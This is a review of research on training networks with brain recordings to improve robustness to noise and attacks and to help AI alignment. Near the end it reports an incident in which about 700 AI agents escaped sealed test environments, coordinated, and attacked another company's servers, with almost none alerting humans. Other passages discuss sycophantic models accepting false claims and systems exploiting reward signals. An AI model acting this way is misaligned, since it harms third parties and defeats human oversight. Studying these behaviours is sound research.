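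where CKA compares one layer of the student with one layer of the teacher on each batch of pictures. The pictures come from the student's own dataset. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and it can have a different design and know different categories, because CKA needs only the similarities between pictures.

The teachers had learned to classify pictures with 15 kinds of corruption. The students trained only on clean pictures, and Pogoncheff and Beyeler tested them on clean pictures and on pictures with four other kinds of corruption. The table shows averages over three student designs. "Gap recovered" is the gain transferred from teacher to student, as a share of the gain from training the student directly on corrupted pictures.

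| Teacher's dataset → student's dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy with BIRD | Gap recovered by BIRD | Gap recovered by next best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 52.6% | 57.1% | 32.6% | 16.2% |
| CIFAR-100 → Tiny ImageNet | 21.3% | 25.7% | 23.4% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-10 → Tiny ImageNet | 21.3% | 24.3% | 16.2% | 5.8% |

BIRD also worked when the student was 25 times larger than its teacher. It did better than training the student to reproduce the teacher's activity through a linear mapping, which supports Li and colleagues' choice of a similarity penalty. But training directly on corrupted pictures was far more effective.

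Pogoncheff and Beyeler compared 432 pairs of teachers and students to find out what makes a good teacher. The best single predictor of success was how well the teacher's features could identify objects in corrupted pictures, which explained more than half of the variation in the results. Adding two measures of how useful those features were for the student's own task raised the share explained to between 74 and 85 percent.

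The results for language were less consistent. Pogoncheff and Beyeler trained larger GPT-2 students on the answers of a small GPT-2 teacher, with and without BIRD. On science questions, BIRD raised the share of the gap recovered from 17.7 to 24.2 percent for the largest model. On a test of common sense, it helped one student and hurt the other. On yes-or-no questions, no student did better than the teacher, with or without BIRD. Pogoncheff and Beyeler also warn that a student could pick up a teacher's harmful behaviour in the same way.

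BIRD weakens the case for recording brains to protect networks against noise and blur, because software can corrupt any number of pictures and so produce a suitable teacher with little effort. But BIRD needs a teacher that already has the desired quality. Brain recordings would be most valuable for qualities that people have and that nobody yet knows how to train into a network, possibly including human-level resistance to attacks. Pogoncheff and Beyeler's main experiments did not test attacks or include a teacher fitted to neurons. Their finding about good teachers suggests that anyone planning to use one could start with an easy check of whether objects in degraded pictures can still be identified from its features.

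## How large the robustness gains are and what causes them

A network trained on brain data is usually more robust to noise or adversarial attacks than an ordinary network of the same design. For practical purposes, an ordinary network is a weak baseline, because adversarial training already makes networks much harder to fool. The table lists the main vision experiments, their controls, and how they compare with a strong defence. The mouse V1 noise result and the monkey IT figures come from a summary by Mineault and colleagues, and the monkey V1 attack result comes from the 2023 study of spatial frequency by Li and colleagues.

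| Signal | Network | Controls | Gain over ordinary training | Comparison with a strong defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1 | ResNet18 | Shuffled similarities; similarities from VGG19 | 22.5 points on noisy pictures; smallest successful attack 36% larger | Adversarial training withstood attacks more than eight times as large |
| Monkey V1 | VGG-19 | Shuffled responses (corruptions only) | Robustness score of 1.18 instead of 1.00 on corruptions; smallest successful attack 37% larger | Training on the corruptions themselves; none for attacks |
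| Monkey IT | CORnet-S | Random targets; shuffled recordings | 20.9 points under attack on pictures like those used in training; 11.1 on other photographs | None listed in the summary |
| Human EEG | ResNet50 | Shuffled EEG; random numbers | Median of 4.3 points (L2) and 2.2 points (L∞) under gradient attacks | The researchers acknowledge that other defences do better |
| Human fMRI | ResNet18 | Untrained predictor; responses to other pictures; weight decay | More of its clean accuracy kept under five kinds of attack | None |
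| Fixed model of monkey V1 | ResNet50 | Parts of the model removed | 34.7 points under attack | Almost as accurate as adversarial training |

These gains are not on a common scale. The 20.9-point gain for monkey IT was measured against attacks that changed no pixel by more than 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step. A standard test for ImageNet networks allows changes of up to four steps. The four adversarially trained networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* still classified between 42 and 62 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly under AutoAttack with that four-step limit. A large gain against tiny changes may be of little use against the larger changes that existing defences already withstand.

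The fixed V1 model nearly matched adversarial training, which makes it look like an exception, but Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) suggest in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* that earlier tests may have overestimated the robustness of networks of this kind. They could not run AutoAttack on any of the seven in their collection, and they blame altered or masked gradients. The random noise inside the V1 model is a likely cause, because it makes the gradient differ from one run to the next. Li and colleagues point out that some defences based on randomness have failed once attackers averaged over many runs, though Hoak and colleagues did not show that this would happen here. Removing the noise lowered the V1 model's accuracy under attack by 30.6 points, so much of its apparent robustness depends on the noise, which is the hardest part of the model to test.

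### A robust network in place of the brain

Mineault and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much protection a network could gain by copying a robust teacher. They replaced the brain with an artificial network, which can supply any amount of noise-free data. The task was MNIST-1D, a set of computer-generated signals based on handwritten digits. They adversarially trained the teacher, a small convolutional network with three hidden layers, on many examples.

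They then trained some students on only the teacher's labels. They trained others to also match the similarities between examples at each of the teacher's three convolutional layers, much as the mouse-trained network matched similarities in V1. No student was trained on attacked examples.

On the smallest dataset, the student trained only on labels was right 45 percent of the time under attack. Matching the teacher's similarities raised this to 62 percent, and adversarial training raised it to 68 percent. Matching closed about three quarters of the gap between label-only and adversarial training without training on any attacked examples. It also improved accuracy on clean examples.

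A student network can learn robustness from clean examples because the teacher's representations of them show which details it ignores. Suppose two examples differ mainly in a faint detail that an attacker could exploit. A robust teacher represents them almost identically, so a student trained to match the similarities between the teacher's representations must learn to give that detail little weight. Training on labels alone doesn't require this, since a network can use the detail and still answer correctly.

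Some of the 17-point gain may come from the teacher having learned from far more data than the student, because its internal activity conveys some of that knowledge whether or not the teacher is robust. Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating the simulation with a teacher that had seen just as many examples but no attacks.

Combining matching with adversarial training added at most one point to adversarial training alone. Mineault and colleagues estimate that roughly doubling the computation used for adversarial training would achieve the same. This is a small gain for anyone who can already use adversarial training, even though the simulated teacher was much easier to copy than a brain, because the student had access to every unit in the layers it copied and the teacher was also an artificial network.

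When Mineault and colleagues moved to CIFAR-10 and added noise to the teacher's activity, the benefit shrank and eventually vanished. If the teacher responds similarly to two images, noise can make those responses look unrelated, which gives the student the wrong target for that pair.

In one respect, the simulations may underestimate how much robustness a network could gain from copying a brain. The teacher's robustness came from adversarial training, so a student with the same training had little left to learn from it. A brain might resist attacks in ways that adversarial training doesn't produce, and copying it could then add more than one point. The attacks on monkey neurons give limited support for this, because individual IT sites were about as sensitive as units in adversarially trained networks, although the whole population may be more robust.

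Mineault and colleagues conclude that using brain data directly to make networks robust has rather limited promise. They are more optimistic that understanding how brains form robust representations could inspire new defences.

### Brain content or any useful target

Training on brain recordings could make a network more robust for several reasons. The recordings might provide something specific to the brain, or they might be one of many informative targets that would help. They might also shift the network toward coarse structure, or make its output smoother, as any additional constraint would. These explanations can overlap, and testing each one requires a different control.

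Training on shuffled recordings gave no overall benefit in the monkey V1 and fMRI experiments, but it kept part of the gain in the mouse V1 and EEG experiments. No shuffled control can show that a useful target has to come from a brain.

For that, researchers need a target from another source. In the mouse experiment, similarities from VGG19 protected against attacks no better than shuffled ones, so an informative target isn't enough. But the monkey experiment's Oracle passed on robustness that came from training on corrupted images, and thresholded pixel similarities matched the mouse data on several tests. Only some artificial targets seem to have the useful property.

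The case for pixels is stronger because the pixel target also fails where the mouse data does. In another version of their pixel study, *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) tested an attack called SimBA, which changes one pixel or frequency component at a time and keeps each change that lowers the network's confidence in the correct class. Neither the pixel target nor the mouse data protected against SimBA, and networks trained with either one performed almost identically. The pixel and neural similarities also have a correlation of 0.83. Since the two targets help against the same attacks and fail against the same one, they probably work in much the same way.

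Pixels are a less plausible substitute for later brain areas, which represent objects and categories. In the fMRI experiment, guidance from later areas generally improved robustness more, which is some evidence that the content of the brain data matters there. However, none of the experiment's controls used the late layers of an ordinary trained network as a target, and these might have worked as well.

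### Smoother outputs

A smooth network is one whose output changes slowly as the picture changes. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by a score of m, and this lead can shrink by at most L for each unit of change in the picture. Then no attack smaller than

m / L

can succeed. If the lead is 2 and L is 10, an attack needs a size of at least 0.2. Halving L doubles this to 0.4, provided the lead stays the same. Anything that smooths a network without weakening its correct answers can therefore make it more robust, whether or not the smoothing has anything to do with the brain.

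The networks that Shao and colleagues guided with fMRI were smoother than their controls, and those guided by later areas were generally the smoothest. They also resisted attacks designed for an ordinary network better than equally smooth networks trained with weight decay.

That test may favour the guided networks, though. An attack designed for one network tends to work on others with similar representations. Shao and colleagues found that the weight-decay networks' representations closely resembled those of an ordinary network, while the guided networks' were less similar. The attacks may have failed on the guided networks partly because of this difference, which wouldn't make them harder to attack directly. The guided networks' greater reliance on shape is better evidence that the fMRI data did more than smooth the networks, because it doesn't depend on attacks transferring between networks.

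### Low spatial frequencies

A preference for coarse structure fits the mouse results much better than the monkey results. Li and colleagues compared the two by finding the smallest successful attacks on each network and measuring the spatial frequency below which half of each set's power lay. An attack has to change what the network relies on, so a lower frequency suggests that the network relies more on coarse structure.

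Training on mouse data lowered this frequency from 0.442 to 0.316 cycles per pixel and increased the average size of the smallest successful attack by 131 percent. Training on monkey data barely lowered the frequency, from 0.316 to 0.306, but still increased the attack size by 37 percent. The two experiments used different networks and pictures, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But a 3 percent change in frequency is unlikely to explain most of the increase from monkey data.

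The difference is consistent with the neurons' preferred spatial frequencies. A typical mouse V1 neuron prefers about 2.7 cycles of light and dark across the picture the animal saw, and a typical monkey neuron about 16.3. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 encodes other robust features that aren't coarse. But the cutoff in the hybrid-image test shifted more in the monkey-trained network, falling from 0.426 to 0.376, so coarse structure may still contribute. Safarani and colleagues' reconstructions also suggested that frequency was only part of the explanation.

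Researchers can test the frequency explanation more directly by blurring or scrambling the training pictures, which changes a network's frequency preference without using brain data. Shao and colleagues found that scrambling parts of the pictures reproduced little of the fMRI-guided networks' robustness, and that filtering the pictures gave no advantage. A blurring layer did work well on CIFAR-10, so the frequency explanation may hold best for tiny pictures and the mouse data.

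No experiment has yet combined all these controls. A decisive one would train copies of the same network on real recordings, shuffled recordings, features from an ordinary classifier and features from an adversarially trained one. It would also include a network with weight decay tuned to match the smoothness of the network trained on real recordings, and another with the same frequency shift as that network. Researchers would then attack every network directly, at the sizes they use to test strong defences, to see how much of the robustness gain depends on real brain data.

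### Correlations across existing networks

Hoak and colleagues compared 118 existing networks, using 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, to see whether the more brain-like ones are harder to fool. The neural benchmarks measure how well a network matches recordings from primate visual cortex, the behavioural ones how well it matches people's responses, and the engineering ones how well it handles distorted or unusual pictures. The researchers attacked each network with AutoAttack, with changes to the pictures limited to a quarter, a half or one full brightness step.

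The average neural score explained at most 13 percent of the variation in accuracy under attack (a correlation of about 0.36). The behavioural average explained 7.1 percent for the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with accuracy under the stronger ones. The engineering average, which measures accuracy on unusual pictures, explained up to 27 percent, so it predicted resistance to attacks better than similarity to the brain did.

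Some individual benchmarks correlated with robustness much more strongly than the averages did. The strongest correlations included those for how well a network predicted V1 and V2 responses to texture images, and how often it chose an object's shape over its texture when the two conflicted. Hoak and colleagues describe these as measures of texture selectivity, which is confusing because the conflict tests give higher scores to networks that choose shape. The shape result fits the fMRI experiment, in which the more robust networks also relied more on shape. But with 106 benchmarks, some of the highest correlations are probably inflated by chance. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness under the stronger attacks.

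*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tests whether robust networks categorize pictures as people do. The researchers searched the output of an image generator for pictures that two robust networks confidently placed in different categories, such as lion and race car. They made 1,008 of these pictures from eight categories, and ten people judged each one by choosing between the two networks' answers.

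The four targeted networks agreed with people at chance level partly because of this design. Each picture set two networks against each other, and a person could agree with only one, so the networks' average score had to be 50 percent. One network could still have scored well above the others, but none did, and their scores ranged from 48.6 to 51.3 percent. In simulations where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored between 85.5 and 87.9 percent. The majority choice of the other nine people matched an individual's answer about 86 percent of the time.

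This constraint does not apply to a further 17 robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Within this group, the more robust networks did not agree with people significantly more often. However, all 17 ranked near the top of a robustness leaderboard, and a relationship is harder to detect among networks with similar scores.

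The gap probably arises because adversarial training only requires a network's answer to stay the same within a small distance of each training picture. It doesn't determine where the boundary between two categories should lie in regions farther from the training pictures, and the generated pictures came from those regions.

Neither study can show what training on brain data would do, because existing networks differ in architecture, training images and many other ways that could each affect both robustness and similarity to the brain. Making networks more robust can also make them more brain-like. For example, *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that it brings the spatial frequencies they prefer closer to those of monkey V1.

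Training on recordings also raises brain alignment differently from ordinary training. An ordinary network's high alignment score is a by-product of its design and training, which also produce its other properties. A network trained to match the brain can raise its score by changing features that have little to do with robustness. Likewise, a weak correlation between alignment and robustness across existing networks doesn't show that brain data are useless, because a network trained on recordings might learn something that none of them has.

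Shao and colleagues' experiments show that reliance on a frequency band can correlate strongly with robustness without causing it. Across their guided and control networks, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with reliance on the middle band (28 to 56 cycles per picture), yet training networks to favour that band made them less robust. The correlation for frequencies below 3.5 cycles was 0.87. Training networks to favour both bands brought their frequency profile closer to that of the guided networks, but left them easier to fool than ordinary networks.

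## Whether brain-like representations help with AI alignment

Resistance to noise and attacks makes an AI system more dependable, but the system can still pursue the wrong aims. Developers shape those aims largely through people's judgments of a model's outputs. The reward model used to train a chatbot in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns which answers people chose but not how they chose them. Mineault and colleagues argue that brain recordings could provide some of this missing information.

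### Supervising the process behind a judgment

Process supervision rewards a model for following the right steps as well as for reaching the right answer. It has improved language models' mathematical reasoning, where people can check each written step. Mineault and colleagues propose extending it to brain data because brain recordings reflect the process that produced a decision.

Suppose a model learns from people's judgments of two kinds of cases. In one, someone deliberately hurts another person, and people call it wrong. In the other, someone means no harm and does none, and people call it acceptable. The model can fit these judgments by considering either intentions or outcomes, but the two rules give different answers for accidents and failed attempts, which the training cases don't include. If brain recordings showed that people were thinking about intentions, training on the recordings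 could push the model toward the rule people use.

In this example it would be easier to ask people for their reasons, or to add some accidents to the training cases. The argument is stronger where people can't explain themselves. Mineault and colleagues mention moral judgments, complex emotions, and automatic reactions such as swerving to avoid a crash. They also mention trust, intent and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), where researchers may want to know whether a person's inner state matches their behaviour.

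Written reasons can also be a poor guide to how a language model reaches its moral judgments. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that models gave nearly the same explanations across six quite different dilemmas. These explanations clustered at stages five and six of a standard scale of moral development, while stage four is the most common among human adults. The paper proposes that alignment training teaches a model to sound like a mature moral reasoner without the development that normally leads there, which it calls "moral ventriloquism". If so, training on more written examples of good reasoning might only improve the rhetoric. Brain data would not necessarily solve this, because a model could learn to predict a person's brain activity without using that prediction in its decisions.

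Mineault and colleagues suggest having a model generate hidden "brain tokens" before it writes an answer. These tokens would represent the brain activity of a person working on the same problem, and the answer would depend on them. They also suggest training a Go program to explore possible moves about as often as brain activity indicates that people consider them. They favour recording brain activity during complex games that involve cooperation, ethical choices and reasoning about other minds, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, and collecting at least ten hours of data from each player.

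*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) makes a similar proposal for the brain's valuation system, which includes the ventral striatum, associated with predicting rewards, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which represents how much a person values each option. Because brain recordings are scarce, Donoso suggests using them only for the most valuable training steps, through "reinforcement learning from human brain" and "chain of thought from human brain". The proposal is theoretical. Some robotics studies have used EEG signals of reward or error to guide learning, but Donoso finds little research that trains models on higher-level valuation.

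### When recordings could add to behaviour

Behavioural data is much easier to collect than brain data, so Mineault and colleagues say that large-scale brain recording needs to provide either information that behaviour can't or more information per dollar.

Donoso points out that all voluntary actions originate in brain activity, so a perfect record of the brain would contain everything that behaviour reveals. Real recordings are noisy and incomplete. Let V be what a person values, A everything the person says and does, and R the recording. The first condition is then

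I(V; R | A) > 0

which means that the recording adds information about V for someone who already knows A.

Some evidence suggests that brain recordings can reveal how confident people are. Poli, Cinel and colleagues (2025) studied team decisions in virtual reality and found that when an AI system was deceptive, reaction times and stated confidence stopped being reliable guides, but an estimate of confidence from EEG remained reliable. Trust has been harder to measure. *Detecting Trust Calibration Traits in AI with EEG Signals for Speech Deception* (2025) used models to predict from EEG whether people trusted an AI system too much, too little or about the right amount. With each category weighted equally, the models scored only 53 to 55 percent, too low to label individual judgments reliably.

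Brain signals might also reveal what kind of mistake an AI system has made. AlphaGalileo's *KAIST Develops AI That Can Sense "That's Not What I Meant"* describes a method from KAIST, a South Korean university, that uses two signals. One occurs when events unfold unexpectedly, and the other when the result is better or worse than expected. The AI system treats the first as a sign that it has the right goal but the wrong method, and the second as a sign that it has the wrong goal. In simulations, it adapted faster than existing approaches, even when the person's goal suddenly changed or some feedback was missing.

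Most users could say which kind of mistake it was. Brain recordings would matter more for people who can't easily speak or type, such as some people with the motor neuron disease ALS. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies how EEG could guide a language model's output for these users. This meets the first condition in a practical sense, but helping a model serve one person during use doesn't show that training on brain data would give it better aims in general.

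For the second condition, Mineault and colleagues compare how much information people can transmit through behaviour and through devices that decode their brain activity.

| Channel | Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Speaking | 39 |
| Behaviour | Many other deliberate actions | At most 10 |
| EEG | Spelling by looking at flickering symbols | 16.86 |
| Electrodes in the brain | Decoding attempted speech | 13.33 |
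| fMRI | Decoding text | 6.95 |
| Electrodes in the brain | Decoding handwriting | 6.56 |
| EEG | Spelling without flickering symbols | 1.31 |
| Functional ultrasound | Decoding intended movements | 0.087 |
| Near-infrared light through the skull | Choosing among three options | 0.078 |

Mineault and colleagues use 10 bits per second as a benchmark. Electrodes in the brain can reach it, and fMRI comes within a factor of two. EEG's high figure is misleading because each symbol flickers at its own rate and the device mainly detects which one the person is looking at. Functional ultrasound does poorly, but it has covered only a tiny part of the brain so far, and they think a larger field of view could put it above the benchmark. They also cite a thin array of surface electrodes that reached 45 bits per second when decoding what the subject saw, though nobody had yet used it in people.

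Cost makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose a scanner costs $500 an hour and an online worker $15. At 6.95 bits per second, the scanner provides about 50 bits per dollar, while a worker who produces 10 bits per second provides 2,400. Mineault and colleagues also consider fMRI too expensive to scale up and see it mainly as a way to test the idea. Methods that pool data from listeners, like Moussa and Toneva's, reduce the scanning each new person needs, but probably not by enough to close a gap this large.

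However, these rates measure how fast people can deliberately send a message, which they could usually type instead. They don't measure how much a recording reveals about an unspoken reason. The behavioural benchmark may also be too high. AligNet's participants, for example, provided at most about 0.2 bits per second with their odd-one-out choices. A recording made during each choice could add a lot to that, even if it revealed only a little about the reason for the choice. So the first condition matters more for AI alignment than the second, and the published rates are little evidence of whether brain data meet it.

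### Fine-tuning on moral judgments

Mineault and colleagues cite one direct attempt to use fMRI to improve language models' moral judgments, which gave a null result. The recordings came from an older MIT experiment in which people read about deliberate and accidental moral violations, as well as neutral actions, and rated how moral each action was on a four-point scale.

The team fine-tuned four models from the BERT family. One linear output used a model's summary of a scenario to predict 1,024 numbers describing activity across the reader's brain. Another classified actions as morally acceptable or not, using common-sense questions from ETHICS, a collection of written scenarios with moral labels. The team then compared models trained on both the fMRI data and the ETHICS questions with models trained on ETHICS alone.

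Over 450 training runs, adding the fMRI data didn't consistently improve accuracy. The larger BERT model gained 2.5 percent on the ordinary test questions and 1 percent on a harder set, both within the margin of error. The largest of the four models did best overall, with or without brain data.

The fine-tuned models also didn't predict brain activity significantly better than the original ones, so the training had failed to make them more brain-like. The experiment therefore can't show whether more brain-like moral representations would improve a model's judgments.

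Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data. The way the team used the data may also have contributed. fMRI measured brain activity every two seconds as people read a scenario, and the team tried training on an average, on the end of each sentence, or on a single moment. A single moment near the end worked best for three of the four models. A brief judgment about intent may have only a weak effect on such a measurement, especially when the signal also reflects reading, vision and preparation to press a button.

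The experiment also didn't test what a model could learn from the participants' ratings alone, though the team had those ratings as well as the brain data. This is the most important comparison for the first condition. Even a clear improvement from fMRI would have left open whether the four-point ratings, which cost almost nothing to collect, could have done the same.

### Human-like similarities and the learning of values

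The evidence is more encouraging for human similarity judgments. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether an agent learns people's values faster if its judgments of which actions are similar match theirs. For example, people would want a robot that is told off for stealing candy to conclude that it shouldn't steal other things either, without having to try stealing them first.

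Wynn and colleagues adapted situations from ETHICS into descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100 and how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers also obtained similarities from 16 models that turn text into lists of numbers, and asked four versions of GPT to rate the similarity of each pair of actions.

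The agent was a simple learning algorithm whose only representation of the actions was one of these similarity tables. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions drawn at random from a set of 25. Its reward was the chosen action's average human rating, plus a little noise. A score below 50 counted as an immoral choice. Wynn and colleagues then tested the agent on the other 25 actions without further learning.

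In the mathematical version of the problem, the agent predicts the scores of new actions as

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y holds the scores of the actions it has tried, K the similarities among those actions, and K* their similarities to the new ones. Suppose it has tried only stealing candy, with a score of −1 on a scale where 0 is neutral. If its similarity to stealing a bicycle is 0.8 (and an action's similarity to itself is 1), the agent predicts −0.8 for the bicycle. If its representation treats the two as almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.1, it predicts −0.1 and is more likely to try it.

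Agents with more human-like similarity tables earned higher rewards and made fewer immoral choices, both while learning and on the new actions. As the theory predicted, similarities between old and new actions mattered more than similarities among the old ones. Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with ratings for ten values, including honesty and fairness, each averaged over 20 people. The main exception was ratings of an action's difficulty, where human-like similarities gave no significant benefit on new actions. The researchers suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual.

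These results are correlations across language models. Older and weaker models may have less human-like similarities and also capture less of what the sentences mean, so some of the benefit may come from understanding the text better. In a control, Wynn and colleagues rewarded the agent for the number of characters in each description. Human similarities didn't work best on that task, so they don't help with everything. But the control doesn't separate human-likeness from a general understanding of the text, since counting characters requires neither.

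Wynn and colleagues also ran more than 2,300 simulated experiments in which they corrupted the agent's table of similarities by different amounts. Changing the similarities directly gives better evidence of cause and effect. Performance fell as the table became less accurate, and below a certain accuracy the agent did worse than one that ignored similarities. However, they had calculated the correct table from the moral scores. The simulations therefore show that an agent learns quickly when its representation already contains the answers, and real human similarities are a much less direct guide to those answers.

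Human-like representations can make values easier to teach, but they don't determine which values an agent learns. In these experiments, the agent's goal came from people's ratings, which determined every reward. The equation above multiplies the scores by fixed similarities, so reversing every score reverses every prediction. An agent rewarded for harmful actions would learn just as quickly which actions to choose, and would generalize just as well to new kinds of harm.

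Wynn and colleagues used no brain data. Brain recordings might help in the same way if they are a good way to make a model's similarities more human-like, but ordinary similarity ratings are cheaper and more direct. The study's ratings came from English speakers in the United States, and the researchers warn against using the dataset to certify that a model is moral.

### Early visual cortex and sycophancy

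Deployed chatbots can be sycophantic, abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees. In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that take both images and text resist this pressure better when their visual representations are more like the brain's.

They chose 12 openly available models with between 256 million and 10 billion parameters. To measure brain alignment, they fitted a linear readout from the image-processing part of each model to fMRI data from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. To measure sycophancy, they made false claims to the models about photographs, such as that a clearly visible dog wasn't there. If a model disagreed, they applied more pressure in a second message. Each model received 6,400 such prompts, 76,800 in total.

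Models ended up accepting between 3.7 and 99.5 percent of false claims. Shah and colleagues found no significant relationship between this share and brain alignment across the visual cortex as a whole (a correlation of −0.255, p = 0.42). Of the six groups of brain areas they then examined separately, early visual cortex (V1, V2, V3 and V4) had the strongest correlation, at −0.441. Models that matched this group better tended to be less sycophantic.

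The statistics support this relationship less strongly than Shah and colleagues suggest when they call it reliable. One method gave an interval of −0.740 to −0.031 for the correlation, which just excludes zero. In a permutation test, 7.1 percent of random shuffles of the sycophancy scores among the models produced a correlation at least this negative. Neither analysis corrects for testing six groups of areas. The most striking result, a correlation of −0.597 for claims that a visible object was absent, was the only one of 30 combinations with a p-value below 0.05, and it didn't survive a correction for multiple tests. If there were no real effects, 30 independent tests would be expected to produce one or two such results.

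They also removed each model in turn and found that the correlation stayed negative all 12 times. They treat this as strong evidence, with a probability below 0.001 if there were no real relationship, but that figure assumes the 12 results are independent, and any two of them share ten of their 11 models. The check does show that no single model is responsible for the correlation being negative, although removing PaliGemma2, which had the worst match to early visual cortex and the highest sycophancy, weakened it to −0.325.

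Other factors also strongly affect how often a model accepts false claims. Qwen2-VL-2B matched early visual cortex best but accepted 73.1 percent of the false claims. Its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, matched the cortex slightly less well and accepted 8.5 percent. Most of this difference arose after the second message. When the models had first disagreed with a claim, that message changed the older model's answer in 69 percent of cases and the newer model's in 0.7 percent. Shah and colleagues think training to follow instructions caused the difference, which suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy substantially without making a model's vision more brain-like.

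Another problem with the measure is that every claim was false, so a model that always answers "agree" would score 100 percent even if it ignored both the picture and the pressure. Three of the models accepted exactly 80.7 percent of the claims in the first message, which may reflect a habit of agreeing. Adding true claims would show whether a model was giving in to the user or agreeing with every claim.

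Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They propose training the visual part of a model to match early visual cortex, then measuring the model's sycophancy again. Such an experiment should include, as a control, a copy of the model trained on shuffled brain recordings. It would also help to compare the result with that of ordinary training on conversations in which the user is wrong.

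### Knowing what people value and caring about it

The most basic objection to using brain-like representations for AI alignment is that a system can share people's concepts without sharing their goals. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who worked on the roadmap with Mineault, describes an example in The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026). In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were taking a cybersecurity test, each in a supposedly sealed environment. They broke out and began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined a several-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

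One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." When another urged it to continue, it dropped the objection and went back to work. A few agents withdrew, but almost none tried to alert a human. Zador says a system knows an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares about the harm if that knowledge changes what it does. By these definitions, most of the agents knew their actions were harmful but didn't care.

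Training for more human-like representations mainly improves what a system knows, and language models already know a lot about human morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which simple linear readouts could identify moral concepts in the internal activity of models that hadn't been trained specifically on morality. Other studies it reviews found that models made concrete judgments that didn't match their stated principles, and changed their justifications depending on who seemed to be asking. The blogger dynomight divides alignment into making an AI system know what people want, making it want to do that, and making it succeed. On this view, a capable system will have little trouble with the first, and the second is the hard part.

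Goals and concepts aren't fully separate, because a goal depends on the concepts used to express it. A system whose goal is to avoid stealing but that can't tell theft from borrowing will act badly in unfamiliar cases. Better concepts could therefore help a system that already has good goals. Wynn and colleagues likewise call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient. Dynomight thinks even this benefit may be small, because a system whose goal was to do what people want would avoid actions whose effects it was unsure about.

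Brain data could in principle address the second part too, if researchers recorded what motivates people, but most existing recordings come from areas that process vision, sound and language. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* argues that the cortex is best understood as a large learning system, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small, genetically specified components with particular purposes, such as a group of cells that controls hunger-related behaviour. If that is right, matching a model to visual or language cortex would copy what people have learned and leave out the innate drives that direct their learning.

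Zador suggests that AI developers imitate how such drives work, since a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. Mineault and colleagues' roadmap includes a separate proposal to infer the brain's reward functions. Both ideas concern how to design a system's motivation, and developers might be able to use them without training on any brain recordings.

Donoso's proposal to record the valuation system is more direct, but it is unclear which signals a model should learn from. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex responds to the value of many kinds of goods, including food, and its response changes when people exercise self-control. If someone on a diet wants a slice of cake but turns it down, a recording might contain both the desire and the restraint, and a model trained on the desire would learn to offer cake. Donoso sees it as an advantage that some of these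 signals are automatic and need no deliberate action, but people's considered values sometimes require them not to act on their automatic responses.

A system could also learn to exploit a brain signal used as its reward. RLHF can encourage sycophancy because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one, and a flattering answer could raise a neural measure of reward as easily as a written rating. Small, targeted changes to pictures can strongly alter the responses of a monkey's IT neurons. Poli and colleagues' result suggests that some neural signals may be harder to manipulate than people's reports. But the deceptive system in that experiment wasn't trained to change the EEG signal, whereas reinforcement learning would reward any output that raised it.

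### Copying the right parts of the brain

Mineault and colleagues accept that copying the brain indiscriminately would reproduce human tendencies toward deceit, prejudice and war. They also accept that starting from an exemplary person wouldn't solve the problem, because a copy placed in new circumstances might behave unlike the original, just as identical twins can lead very different lives. They propose copying only useful traits, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate and understand other minds.

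Selective copying is easiest in vision, where researchers can directly measure whether matching a brain area makes a network more robust. It is harder for social and moral abilities, which can also be misused. People need to understand what others believe both to help them and to deceive them, and the two may involve much of the same brain activity. Recording people only while they cooperate would not solve this problem, because a model could still use what it learned about other minds to deceive.

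Researchers could perhaps train a model away from unwanted patterns by reversing the error signal, as *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes. But in that experiment, making models less able to predict brain activity also reduced their linguistic competence. Removing everything associated with deceit might likewise leave a model worse at recognizing it. Researchers would therefore need to test how a model behaves after they copy or remove particular brain signals. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that some ways of copying neural systems could increase the risks.

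Brain data might also improve an AI system's abilities more than its safety. Better speech recognition and the ability to learn from fewer examples make a model more useful for any purpose, good or bad. Mineault and colleagues respond that researchers should favour approaches that have a chance of improving safety without greatly increasing capability. The concern is mostly theoretical so far, because the gains from brain data are small and developers can usually get similar gains more cheaply. For the same reason, brain data are unlikely to help safety work much more than ordinary training does.

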